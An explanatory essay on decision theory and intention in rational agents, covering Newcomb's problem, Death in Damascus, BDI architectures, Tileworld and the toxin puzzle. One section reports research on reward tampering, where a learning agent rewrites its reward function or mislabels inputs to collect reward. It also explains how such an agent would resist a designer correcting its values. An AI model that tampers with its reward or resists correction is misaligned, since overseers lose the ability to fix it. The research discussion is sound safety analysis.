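One objection is that agents don't always know what they want. If the agent can't tell whether it has the craving, smoking is still evidence that it does, so it should still abstain according to evidential decision theory. The problem remains even if the agent knows itself fairly well. Suppose its impression of whether it has a craving is right 90% of the time, and the craving itself affects whether it smokes. If the agent seems to notice a craving, its chance of cancer is about 0.72 given that it smokes and 0.49 given that it abstains, so abstaining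 still looks better. With these numbers, its impression has to be right about 97% of the time before smoking looks better.

Eells also assumes that the lesion influences a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion could make someone smoke in some other way, knowing those beliefs and desires would not remove the correlation. Eells could reply that such behaviour isn't a rational choice, but then his defence would cover fewer cases.

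### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is there with probability 0.9 given that you take one box, and 0.1 given that you take both. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking one:

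one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

According to causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains. Critics reply that people who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually don't. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can do nothing about it.

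Eells applies his defence to Newcomb's problem too. The predictor must rely on something that also influences your choice, and if you are rational, it does so through your beliefs and desires. Once you know your beliefs and desires, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so you should take both boxes even according to evidential decision theory.

Huttegger objects that Eells and Jeffrey don't explain how people come to know these things while deliberating. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had modelled the process and found that deliberation need not end with the agent taking both boxes. In his model, the agent assigns a probability p to taking both, and keeps raising the probability of whichever option currently looks better. While the agent is undecided, its choice is strong evidence about the million. As it becomes certain of its choice, it also learns about its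 own beliefs and desires, so the choice becomes weaker evidence.

The *gap* is the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both. Taking one box looks better whenever the gap is more than 0.001, because the gap times $1,000,000 is then more than $1,000. For example, suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's probability that it will take both. When p is one half, the gap is 0.8, so one box looks much better and p falls. It keeps falling until it reaches about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the two options tie. If p fell further, taking both would look better and p would rise again. The agent therefore ends up about 99.97% sure that it will take one box. It ends up taking both only if it was already more than 99.97% sure that it would.

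Eells's defence therefore doesn't guarantee that the two theories agree, even if the agent gets to know its own mind. Huttegger argues that other plausible models of deliberation do lead to taking both boxes. On his account, the theories conflict only when the agent expects to be less than fully effective as an agent.

### When the decision is itself a cause

Spohn accepts causal decision theory but thinks that it recommends taking one box. He distinguishes the act from the *decision situation*, the complex of beliefs and desires that results in an intention and then causes the act. Most diagrams of decisions combine the two in a single node. Spohn calls a diagram *reflexive* if it gives the decision situation a node of its own. He and Eells would draw different reflexive diagrams of Newcomb's problem:

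Eells: prediction ← hidden cause → decision situation → act

Spohn: prediction ← decision situation → act

In Eells's diagram, deciding to take one box does nothing to put the million there. In Spohn's, the decision influences the prediction, so deciding to take one box helps to bring about the million. All the arrows represent ordinary causes that come before their effects. (Spohn uses the same kind of diagram for the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a reward for an intention.)

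Spohn also considers a smaller diagram that leaves out the decision situation. The act and the prediction are still correlated because the decision situation causes both, so the smaller diagram needs an arrow between them. An arrow from the prediction to the act would disappear as soon as the agent deleted the usual causes of its own act. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. This arrow represents the omitted common cause, not backward causation.

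In a variation on the smoking story, there is no lesion, and the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that a rational person who knows this should not smoke and should not even want to. If the desire raises the chance of cancer from 0.1 to 0.8, wanting to smoke and smoking is worth 10 − 80 = −70, while not wanting to and abstaining is worth −10.

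Spohn's advice assumes that the agent's reasoning can remove the desire. If the craving persists no matter what the agent thinks, abstaining is worth −80 and smoking −70, so smoking is the better option. The advice makes more sense for an intention, which reasoning can change, than for a craving.

People may first hear about the boxes in Newcomb's problem when they are standing in front of them, which raises a difficulty about timing. Spohn replies that they may have been committed to taking one box all along, and discover this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people held before anyone asked them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The reply is plausible for someone with a settled policy about such offers, because the policy existed when the predictor studied her. But if someone is still undecided when she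 reaches the boxes, her decision comes too late to have influenced the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes that one should take one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever the agent expects to do, but in other problems its advice depends on that expectation. The best-known example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death has an appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city listed in the book.

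Suppose that the predictions are perfect, survival is worth 10, and the journey costs 1. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x, he should also think that Death will be there with probability x. Causal decision theory therefore values his options at:

Aleppo: 10 × (1 − x) − 1 = 9 − 10x

Damascus: 10x

If he expects to stay, x is near 0 and Aleppo looks better. But when he decides to leave, x rises towards 1, and Damascus looks better again. The options tie when 9 − 10x = 10x, so x = 0.45 and each is worth 4.5.

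Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which a person repeatedly revises such probabilities. One simple rule is to raise the probability of Aleppo by a fixed amount for every point by which it looks better than Damascus, and lower it in the same way when it looks worse. The size of that amount matters if the man starts with an x of 0.20:

| Change in x per point | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
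|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With small changes, he moves steadily towards 0.45. Larger changes make him overshoot before he settles there. In the last row, he never stops changing his mind. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that continuous revision always settles in this problem, and that revision in steps also does if the steps shrink suitably over time.

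At 0.45 the man's options tie, so he has no reason to prefer either city. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must always have beliefs on which the options tie. He identifies having these beliefs with performing a *mixed act*, which takes the man to Aleppo with probability 0.45 and otherwise keeps him in Damascus. James Joyce argues that the man should not choose until he has used all the relevant information freely available to him, including what he learns from his own deliberation. He will then reach the tie and can pick either city.

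Armendt thinks neither requirement is necessary. On his view, causal decision theory recommends whatever looks best given the agent's current beliefs, and its advice can change as those beliefs change. If deliberation takes time or effort, it may be rational to stop early. He suggests that someone who recognises this kind of problem should just pick an option, since more deliberation would only lead to a tie.

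All three accounts allow the man to end up in either city, but they leave a puzzle about how he chooses. Schwarz points out that Skyrms's model ends with beliefs about what the man will do, and doesn't require a further state of indecision that is resolved by chance. If the man knew that he would break the tie by tossing a fair coin, x would be 0.5. Aleppo would then be worth 4 and Damascus 5, so there would be no tie. Arntzenius's mixed act avoids this because its probabilities match the man's beliefs. However, in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such problems Arntzenius's proposal relies on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's approach instead.

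### A murder that would probably fail

Andy Egan used a similar problem as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary is a good shot and doesn't expect to shoot, so at first she thinks she would hit him. Causal decision theory therefore seems to tell her to shoot, although if she does, she will probably miss.

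Armendt replies that Egan takes advice based on Mary's first beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Shooting looks good only while she thinks her chance of hitting is above one half. When she sees that she is about to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and under causal decision theory she should then not shoot. Deciding not to shoot is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so shooting may look better again. Egan's intuition that she should not shoot may come from stopping after the first of these steps.

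This is a good defence against the charge that the theory ignores what Mary has learned. But causal decision theory's advice is stranger when the predictor is perfect. Since the man in Damascus dies wherever he goes, he will get 0 if he stays and −1 if he travels. At the tie he nevertheless values each option at 4.5, because he considers what would happen if he went to a city while the appointment book stayed the same. An online encyclopedia entry, *Death in Damascus*, reports an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce. In the version without a travel cost, the agent at the tie would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives, even though the ticket never pays when the predictor is perfect.

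*Dicing with death* discusses a version in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. The coin cuts his chance of dying from about 1 to one half. Under causal decision theory, it seems he should not pay, because if he is undecided, he already thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city. The article argues that this reasoning ignores how his beliefs will change as he deliberates.

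With the numbers used here, though, no change in his beliefs about Death would make the coin worth paying for. Tossing it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, minus the fee, and whatever x is, either Aleppo or Damascus looks worth at least 4.5. Evidential decision theory recommends tossing the coin, since he expects to get 0 if he stays and −1 if he travels. That recommendation seems better in this problem, whereas causal decision theory's seemed better in the smoking example.

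### Whether we can predict what we are deciding

All these models of deliberation give the agent a probability for each act it is considering. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this was a mistake, and summed up his view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn defended a similar principle in 1977. Both accept that other people can predict what Mr Jones will do, but deny that he can assign probabilities to his own options while he is choosing between them.

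Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines two arguments for this view. One starts from the fact that we can usually measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which he will bet on it. But Mr Jones can make himself win a bet on his own choice. In the earlier example, the train was worth 70 to him and the car 65. Suppose a friend offers him a bet that pays 10 if he drives and costs 1 if he takes the train. He should accept and drive, which is now worth 75, however unlikely he thought it was that he would drive. We therefore can't infer that probability from his acceptance.

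The other argument is that probabilities for an agent's own choices would be useless. To choose between the train and the car, Mr Jones needs to know how likely each is to get him to the meeting. Knowing how likely he is to choose each one doesn't help him decide.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) answers both kinds of argument, among others, and suggests several uses for such probabilities. Joyce and Rabinowicz also reject the view or think the case for it is weak. The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. Similarly, a room has a temperature even if the thermometer used to measure it warms the room. The argument from uselessness works for the train and the car, but not for Death in Damascus, where the man's expectations about himself are evidence about where Death will be.

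Levi's defenders can reply that the man needs a probability only for what is in the appointment book. But if he has no idea what he is about to do, it is hard to explain why that probability should change when he starts to favour Aleppo.

Levi replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Liu and Price also defend the view that deliberation crowds out prediction, by appealing to transparency. If someone asks Mr Jones, while he is deliberating, whether he will take the train, he answers by deciding whether to take it, not by looking for evidence about himself. This seems right about the normal case, but people can also know their own records. A man who has decided to quit smoking five times and failed each time has evidence about his sixth attempt, and would be unwise to ignore it. Vavova describes the disputed view as the claim that taking such evidence into account while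 deliberating is not rational.

Spohn's later work offers a partial compromise. His reflexive models let an agent predict its own actions, including the one it is deciding on now. But he argues that the probability of the present action does not help cause it, so he removes that probability from the simpler model used to make the choice. Predictions about later choices can still matter, as in the traffic report example.

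### Actions that change what the agent wants

Mr Jones's desires stayed the same while he read the traffic report, but some plans change the desires that the agent uses to judge them. Suppose an agent assigns tea a value of 10 and coffee a value of 2. It can have tea now, or follow a plan that first raises the value it assigns to coffee to 12, leaving tea at 10, and then serves it coffee.

The plan results in a drink worth 2 by the agent's present desires and 12 by its later desires. The agent should therefore have tea if it goes by its present desires, and follow the plan if it goes by its later ones. So it may know exactly what each option would cause and still not know which to choose.

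Judging plans by present desires fits the account of action given so far, because those are the desires that exist when the agent acts. But it makes the agent reject any change its present desires don't favour, even one it would later be glad of. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates the problem with his own long uncertainty about whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having a child. He raises the same question about emigrating.

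Judging plans only by how well they satisfy the agent's later desires has a worse problem, because the agent should then come to want whatever is easiest to get. A plan that made it value a glass of water at 1,000 would beat both tea and coffee. The agent could do even better by wanting whatever was going to happen anyway. Its desires would then no longer guide its plans, because it would choose its desires to fit what the plans produced.

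Pettigrew proposes that an agent use both. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he says that his approach owes something to Derek Parfit's view of persons. Parfit held that the ties between a person's earlier and later selves are a matter of degree. Pettigrew treats a person who is making such a choice as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and takes a weighted average of those values. If later desires have weight w and present desires have weight 1 − w, then the options are worth:

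plan: 2 × (1 − w) + 12 × w = 2 + 10w

tea: 10

The plan is better than tea only if w, the weight on the agent's new desires, is more than 0.8. With equal weights the plan is worth 7, so the agent should have tea. If the agent instead treats each day as a separate self with equal weight, and will have its old desires for one day and its new ones for nine, then w is 0.9 and the plan is worth 11, which makes it better than tea. The answer therefore depends on the weights, and a long future can easily outweigh the present.

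Averaging also requires the values to be on a common scale. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility by gambles, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The agent's choices before and after the change can show how much more it values tea than coffee at each time, but they can't show that coffee at 12 later is better than tea at 10 now. We could multiply all the later numbers by ten without changing any later choice, and the average might then favour the plan. The same problem arises when we compare different people's utilities.

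Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers several alternatives to averaging but finds none convincing. We could say that the agent's basic desires never change. Perhaps all it ever wanted was an enjoyable drink, and the plan just makes coffee more enjoyable. This may be true of drinks, but it is less plausible for someone whose politics or religion changes. We could instead give the agent a desire about which desires to have, though that desire might change as well. Or we could say that one set of values is correct whatever the agent wants, but then we would have to find out which one.

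### Agents that can alter their own reward

A program that learns from reward can face the same choice if it can change how its reward is calculated. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper, meaning that tampering would help it get more reward. They distinguish tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with its input.

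In the example of the drinks, the agent's plan can affect its reward in two ways:

plan → drink → reward

plan → later reward function → reward

If the agent tries to maximise whatever reward it will later receive, it has a reason to change its reward function. We can remove that reason by making the agent use its present reward function to judge every plan. The plan then gets a value of 2, and the agent no longer gains anything by changing the function.

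The agent may still care about its later reward function, because that function will affect what it does. Suppose someone offers to change its desires in the morning and let it choose its own drink in the afternoon. It can predict that after the change it will choose coffee, worth 2 by its present desires, over tea, worth 10. It would therefore give up as much as 8 to prevent the change, even if the offer came from a designer correcting a mistake. An agent that assumed it would still choose by its present desires would expect to order tea, so it would have no reason to resist. But its prediction would be wrong, and any plan that relied on that prediction could fail.

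Judging by present desires also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the information that determines its reward. Suppose that its reward function depends only on the label on the cup. The agent could then put a "tea" label on a cup of coffee and get a reward of 10 without changing the function. To remove this incentive, the designers need a reward that depends on what the agent believes is in the cup, given everything it knows, including that it switched the label. This works only as long as the agent has no reason to corrupt its own beliefs.

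Everitt and colleagues conclude that their design principles, used together, can prevent both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals. That conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. Kenton and colleagues' criticism of the recommendation system applies here too, since an agent may be able to affect its reward in a way that the designers left out of the diagram.

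## How a chosen plan becomes a lasting intention

If Mr Jones decides on Tuesday evening to take the train to Wednesday's meeting, the decision has to last until morning, or he will have to deliberate again. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that a decision lasts because it leaves the agent with an intention, and that an intention is distinct from the desires and beliefs that led to it.

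### What an intention adds to desire and belief

Michael Wooldridge's textbook slides *Practical Reasoning Agents* quote an example from Bratman about playing basketball in the afternoon. While Bratman only wants to play, that desire competes with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, so he normally stops weighing the pros and cons and just plays when the afternoon comes.

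An agent can settle on one option even when its desires and beliefs don't favour it over another. Suppose the 9.05 and 9.15 trains would both get Mr Jones to his meeting on time, and he likes them equally. He can still decide on the 9.05, and he will then set his alarm ten minutes earlier than he would have for the 9.15.

Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be compatible with each other. Mr Jones can reasonably want both to attend the meeting and to spend the same morning in the garden, but he makes a mistake if he intends to do both while knowing that he can't. Intentions also require planning. Once he intends to attend the meeting, he has to work out how to get there, whereas he has no need to look up trains while he merely wants to go.

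Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, reply that an intention may still be some combination of desires and beliefs. Perhaps Mr Jones's intention to take the 9.05 is a desire to take it combined with a belief that he will. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, answers that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent. Intentions and ordinary desires play different roles in the design, so the designer has good reason to represent them separately, whatever intentions consist of. This seems right, but it leaves the philosophical question open. Bratman's examples show that an intention is more than the desires and beliefs the agent reasoned from, but it could still consist of other desires and beliefs.

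### Why an agent with limited time should commit itself

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that real agents need intentions because thinking takes time and the world changes while they think. An agent that deliberates too long may end up with a good plan for a situation that no longer exists. An agent with unlimited computing power might not need intentions, because it could work out the best action afresh at every moment. Decision theorists had assumed that the agent already has a list of fully worked-out options to compare. AI planning programs did work out the options, but their designers usually assumed that the world would not change in the meantime.

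Existing plans reduce the amount of thinking an agent has to do by giving it a definite problem to work on and by ruling out options that conflict with what it has already decided. Suppose Mr Jones has eight things to decide about Wednesday, with four options for each. There are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible combinations. If he settles the questions one at a time, and makes each answer fit the earlier ones, he looks at no more than 32 options. This takes much less time, but he may miss the best combination.

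Plans should be partial, since the agent can't foresee everything and planning the distant future in detail is often wasted effort. In one of Bratman and colleagues' examples, a woman plans her lecture, a stop at the bookstore, a meeting and picking up her child from school, but leaves part of the afternoon open. She has also decided to buy a book, but not which route to take to the store or which credit card to use. She has to settle each detail before it is too late to carry out the plan.

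Leaving details open also prevents some conflicts. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay cash for the book. But her partial plan to buy the book still works, because she can use a card.

### When to let a new option in

Plans can save an agent time only if it doesn't keep reconsidering them, but some new information should make it reconsider. Bratman and colleagues therefore propose a *filter* with two parts. The first checks each new option against the agent's existing plans and normally discards the option if it conflicts with them. The second, the *override*, checks for signs that a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If there are any, the agent compares the option with its existing plan, which it may well keep.

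One example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank screen, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Thinks again and turns it up | Yes, this saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Thinks again and repairs it | No, the thinking costs more than it saves |
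| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Thinks again and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube of a worse type | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Uses the tube it brought | No, it misses a small gain |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |

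In the last case, Rosie uses a worse tube than it could have. Bratman and colleagues say this is not a flaw in its design, because the time spent choosing the better tube would have outweighed the benefit of using it.

No override can get every case right, because reopening a question only when that would lead to a worthwhile change requires knowing how the deliberation would end, and then there would be no need to deliberate. An override can reconsider needlessly or miss a worthwhile change, and a designer can only make one mistake rarer by making the other more common. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time. If the available tubes are all much alike, Rosie should use the one it has.

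### The control loop

Programs built on these ideas are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one that stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately and updates them in a loop. It also has a library of plans that people have written in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes the plan relevant), a precondition like those in classical planning, and a body that lists the actions to take and the smaller goals to achieve.

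Suppose Mr Jones buys a gardening robot with two plans for watering the lawn:

sprinkler plan: if the sprinkler works, open the tap, wait an hour and close it

can plan: if there is water in the rain barrel, fill the can, water a patch and repeat

The robot believes that the sprinkler works, but in fact the hose has split.

| Step | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs | The soil is dry and the barrel is full | No water is coming out, so the sprinkler doesn't work |
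| Generate options | Water the lawn or mow it | Use the can, or mow after all |
| Filter | It can't do both, so it compares them and adopts watering | Mowing conflicts with watering, so it discards mowing without a comparison |
| Select a plan | The sprinkler plan | The can plan |
| Execute a step | Open the tap | Fill the can |
| Check the intention | The lawn is dry and can still be watered, so keep it | The same |

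In the second cycle the robot gives up its plan but keeps its intention. If the barrel had been empty too, neither plan would have been usable, and the robot would have dropped the intention as impossible. If it had started to rain, the robot would have dropped the intention once the lawn was wet.

Many details of this design exist to make it fast. Rao and Georgeff had earlier developed a logic of belief, desire and intention, but a program that proved theorems in that logic before acting could take any length of time. The working program therefore stores only simple facts about the present, such as "the barrel is full", and picks from a library of ready-made plans. The robot can't invent a plan, so if the library has none for repairing a split hose, the robot will never repair one, even if there is tape in the shed.

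Rao and Georgeff also describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to 70 or 80 of these agents at once. One agent worked out the best landing order and kept to it until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive at its assigned time. According to classical decision theory, it should have recalculated the whole sequence whenever the wind changed. The trial was still running, so the example shows that engineers found the design practical, but not that it landed aircraft better than the alternatives.

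### Intentions as persistent goals

The robot's last step is a rule about when to give up an intention. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made rules of this kind the basis of a definition. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if:

- it has chosen that p will be true later
- it believes that p is not true now
- it will not abandon this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be

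An agent intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If Mr Jones intends to turn on the tap but first knocks it open with his elbow, he hasn't yet done what he intended.

Munindar Singh found several odd consequences of Cohen and Levesque's precise definition of commitment, and *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) tries to repair them. One is that goals can come true without anyone acting on them. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal for ever. Suppose Mr Jones has a persistent goal of owning a castle, never comes to think it impossible, and is never wrong when he thinks he owns one. He must eventually give up the goal, and the definition lets him do so only when he believes he has a castle. Since he is right about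 that, he must have one, even if he never looks for a castle or saves any money. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put things off for ever, so someone with a persistent goal eventually forms a plan and acts on it, unless he decides the goal is impossible.

It also follows that nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A woodcutter who has just swung his axe can't have a persistent goal of having just swung it, because he knows that he has. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend an action for its outcome, and that the second stroke is meant to deepen the cut.

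Singh's remaining objection is that the theory requires an agent to know every step in advance, including how to fit the steps of one plan between those of another. This would rule out the partial plans that Bratman considers normal. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about with or without a complete plan, from a strong intention, in which the agent believes it is now carrying out a plan that will work.

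A more practical problem is that a persistent goal can outlive the reason for it. In a story from the textbook slides, a man asks his household robot for a beer, hears what brand it is and says "never mind". The robot brings the beer anyway, because it hasn't yet been delivered and delivering it is still possible. For such cases, Cohen and Levesque have a second version of commitment that ties the goal to a further condition, such as the man's still wanting a beer. The agent can drop the goal when it no longer believes that the condition holds. *Modeling Rational Agents within*, an earlier paper by Rao and Georgeff, calls this version relativized.

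After more work at the factory, the robot fetches the man's last beer, smashes the bottle in front of him and leaves. It explains that its commitment ended when delivery became impossible. The robot has followed the rule for dropping goals. A rule about when an agent may give up a goal doesn't by itself forbid the agent from creating those circumstances, so something else, presumably the desire behind the commitment, has to make smashing the bottle a bad option.

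### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question, and researchers built a simple simulated world, Tileworld, to study it. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes and obstacles appear and disappear while it thinks or moves, so a hole may be gone by the time the agent arrives.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare agents with different levels of commitment. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and a *cautious* one reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. According to the textbook slides, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious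 agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a goal had become hopeless and took advantage of lucky opportunities.

Martha Pollack, who had helped design Tileworld, repeated the experiment in a more complicated version in which tiles had shapes and the agent could run out of fuel. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports her results for 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. She ran 51 trials of each combination, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

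Pollack's most committed agent did better on average than her least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not enormous. It was not statistically significant in the slowest world, where scores varied widely between trials, or in the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything. Commitment helped most at the rates in between. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world few new options come up and there is plenty of time to think about them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts the agent more, but so do missed opportunities, and eventually the harm from missed opportunities catches up with the harm from thinking.

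So Pollack did not find the reversal that the slides describe, in which cautious agents overtake bold ones in fast worlds. Her agents had a different filter and a wider range of tasks, and either might account for this. A simple calculation also shows why the result could go either way. Reconsidering is worthwhile if

h × g > c

where h is the probability that it will change the plan, g is the average gain if it does, and c is the cost of the time it takes. A faster world raises h, because the plan is more likely to be out of date. It also raises c, because more opportunities vanish while the agent is thinking. Which effect is larger depends on how long the agent takes to plan, so there can be no best level of caution for a given rate of change alone. An agent that plans instantly and for free may as well reconsider after every step.

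The formula also suggests that reconsidering at fixed intervals is a poor policy, whether the agent is bold or cautious. Suppose that thinking again about his journey would lose Mr Jones 2 points, on the scale where the meeting is worth 100, and that a better plan would gain him 50. If nothing unusual has happened, his chance of finding a better plan might be 0.01. The expected gain from reconsidering is then 0.5, less than the 2 points he would lose, so he should keep walking. If he sees a sign that the 9.05 is delayed, the chance might rise to 0.4 and the expected gain to 20. He should therefore read the sign, which takes a second, and reconsider only if the news is bad. Rao and Georgeff similarly conclude from Kinny and Georgeff's work that an agent that can detect significant changes instantly can limit how often it reconsiders without getting stuck with an outdated plan.

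Tileworld is very artificial, as Pollack says herself, and she chose it because she could control everything in it. The experiments show that commitment can help an agent whose thinking takes time. The exact rate of change at which commitment helps most is specific to Tileworld.

### Whether deciding creates a reason

If intentions are to guide later reasoning, a decision must affect what the agent should do next. This raises a worry that Bratman discussed. Suppose Mr Jones has no good reason to drive to the coast today but decides to go anyway, and he needs petrol to get there. If his intention gives him a reason to buy petrol, he seems to have created that reason just by making a bad decision.

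Bratman replies that an intention provides what he calls a *framework reason*, which affects which options the agent considers and which questions it needs to answer, but doesn't count as a further reason for or against any option. Given his plan, Mr Jones should think about where to get petrol and ignore invitations that would keep him at home, even though the plan doesn't make the trip or the petrol more valuable.

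Another reply, which John Broome developed, is that rationality requires only that Mr Jones not intend to go while refusing to take the necessary means. He can comply by buying petrol or by giving up the trip, and if the trip is a bad idea, he should give it up. Both replies seem to me to avoid the conclusion that intending to go magically creates a reason to go, but neither explains why he should ever stick to a plan when dropping it would be just as consistent.

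One reason to keep to a decision is that deciding often changes the facts. If Mr Jones has bought a ticket for the 9.05 that isn't valid on the 9.15, he now has an ordinary reason to prefer the 9.05. The other reason, which Tileworld illustrates, is that an agent does better over many occasions if it doesn't reopen settled questions without cause. That justifies a general policy of keeping to decisions. It is less clear that it justifies keeping to one on a particular occasion when the agent can see, without any effort, that dropping it would be better.

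### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such an occasion. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind and not drink it.

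Intending to drink the toxin is harder than it sounds. You will have no reason to drink it tomorrow afternoon, because whether you get the money will already be settled. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect to decide against. The contract rules out workarounds such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention.

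Say that the money is worth 1,000 to you and the illness costs 10:

intend to drink, then drink: 990

intend to drink, then don't: 1,000

don't intend to drink: 0

The second line is the best, but you can't plan to follow it, because planning not to drink means not intending to drink.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. You have a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and only reasons for drinking can produce the intention. Similarly, he argues, a large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't make you believe it, because the reward isn't evidence about the moon. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. Mele (1992), in *Intentions,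 Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds that most discussions ask whether the intention would be rational, but the puzzle also raises questions about what intending is.

David Gauthier took the opposite view about what is rational. He thought you should compare whole courses of action, and that intending to drink and then drinking is worth 990, which is far better than nothing. A rational person who understands this can adopt that course, win the money and drink the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon the money is already in the bank, so drinking would only leave you 10 worse off, and it isn't obvious why yesterday's comparison should still matter. Bratman sides with Kavka here, although his own theory says that intentions should be stable. He thinks stability doesn't require you to keep to a plan if you can see that you would never regret dropping it.

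The puzzle looks different for a program. Rao and Georgeff say that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires but can choose what to do with its intentions, which is almost the reverse of what Kavka says about people. A designer could build a program that adopts any goal it is rewarded for adopting and drops a goal only when it is achieved or impossible. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, at midnight this program would intend to drink the toxin the next day. It would then drink it, because drinking would still be possible and not yet done. A program that reviewed its goals as soon as the money arrived would avoid the illness, but if it could at midnight predict that review, it is doubtful that the scanner should register its goal as an intention. So the million goes only to agents committed enough to drink, and being that committed is a disadvantage in nearly every other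 situation.

### Language models in the loop

The gardening robot's main weakness was that someone had to write every plan in its library in advance. A language model can remove much of that work. Given a description of the garden and the split hose, it could suggest taping the hose, a plan no programmer had thought to include. It could also suggest goals or turn a spoken request into one.

Many programs that use language models to carry out tasks already run a loop like this one. The model reads what has happened so far and proposes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. But such a loop needn't contain anything that works as an intention. Each proposal depends on the text the model reads, so if an earlier decision has dropped out of that text, or if something more recent suggests a different action, the model may abandon the decision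 without reconsidering it. The program can then behave like the first robot in the slides' story, which agrees to fetch a beer and explains twenty minutes later that it decided to do something else.

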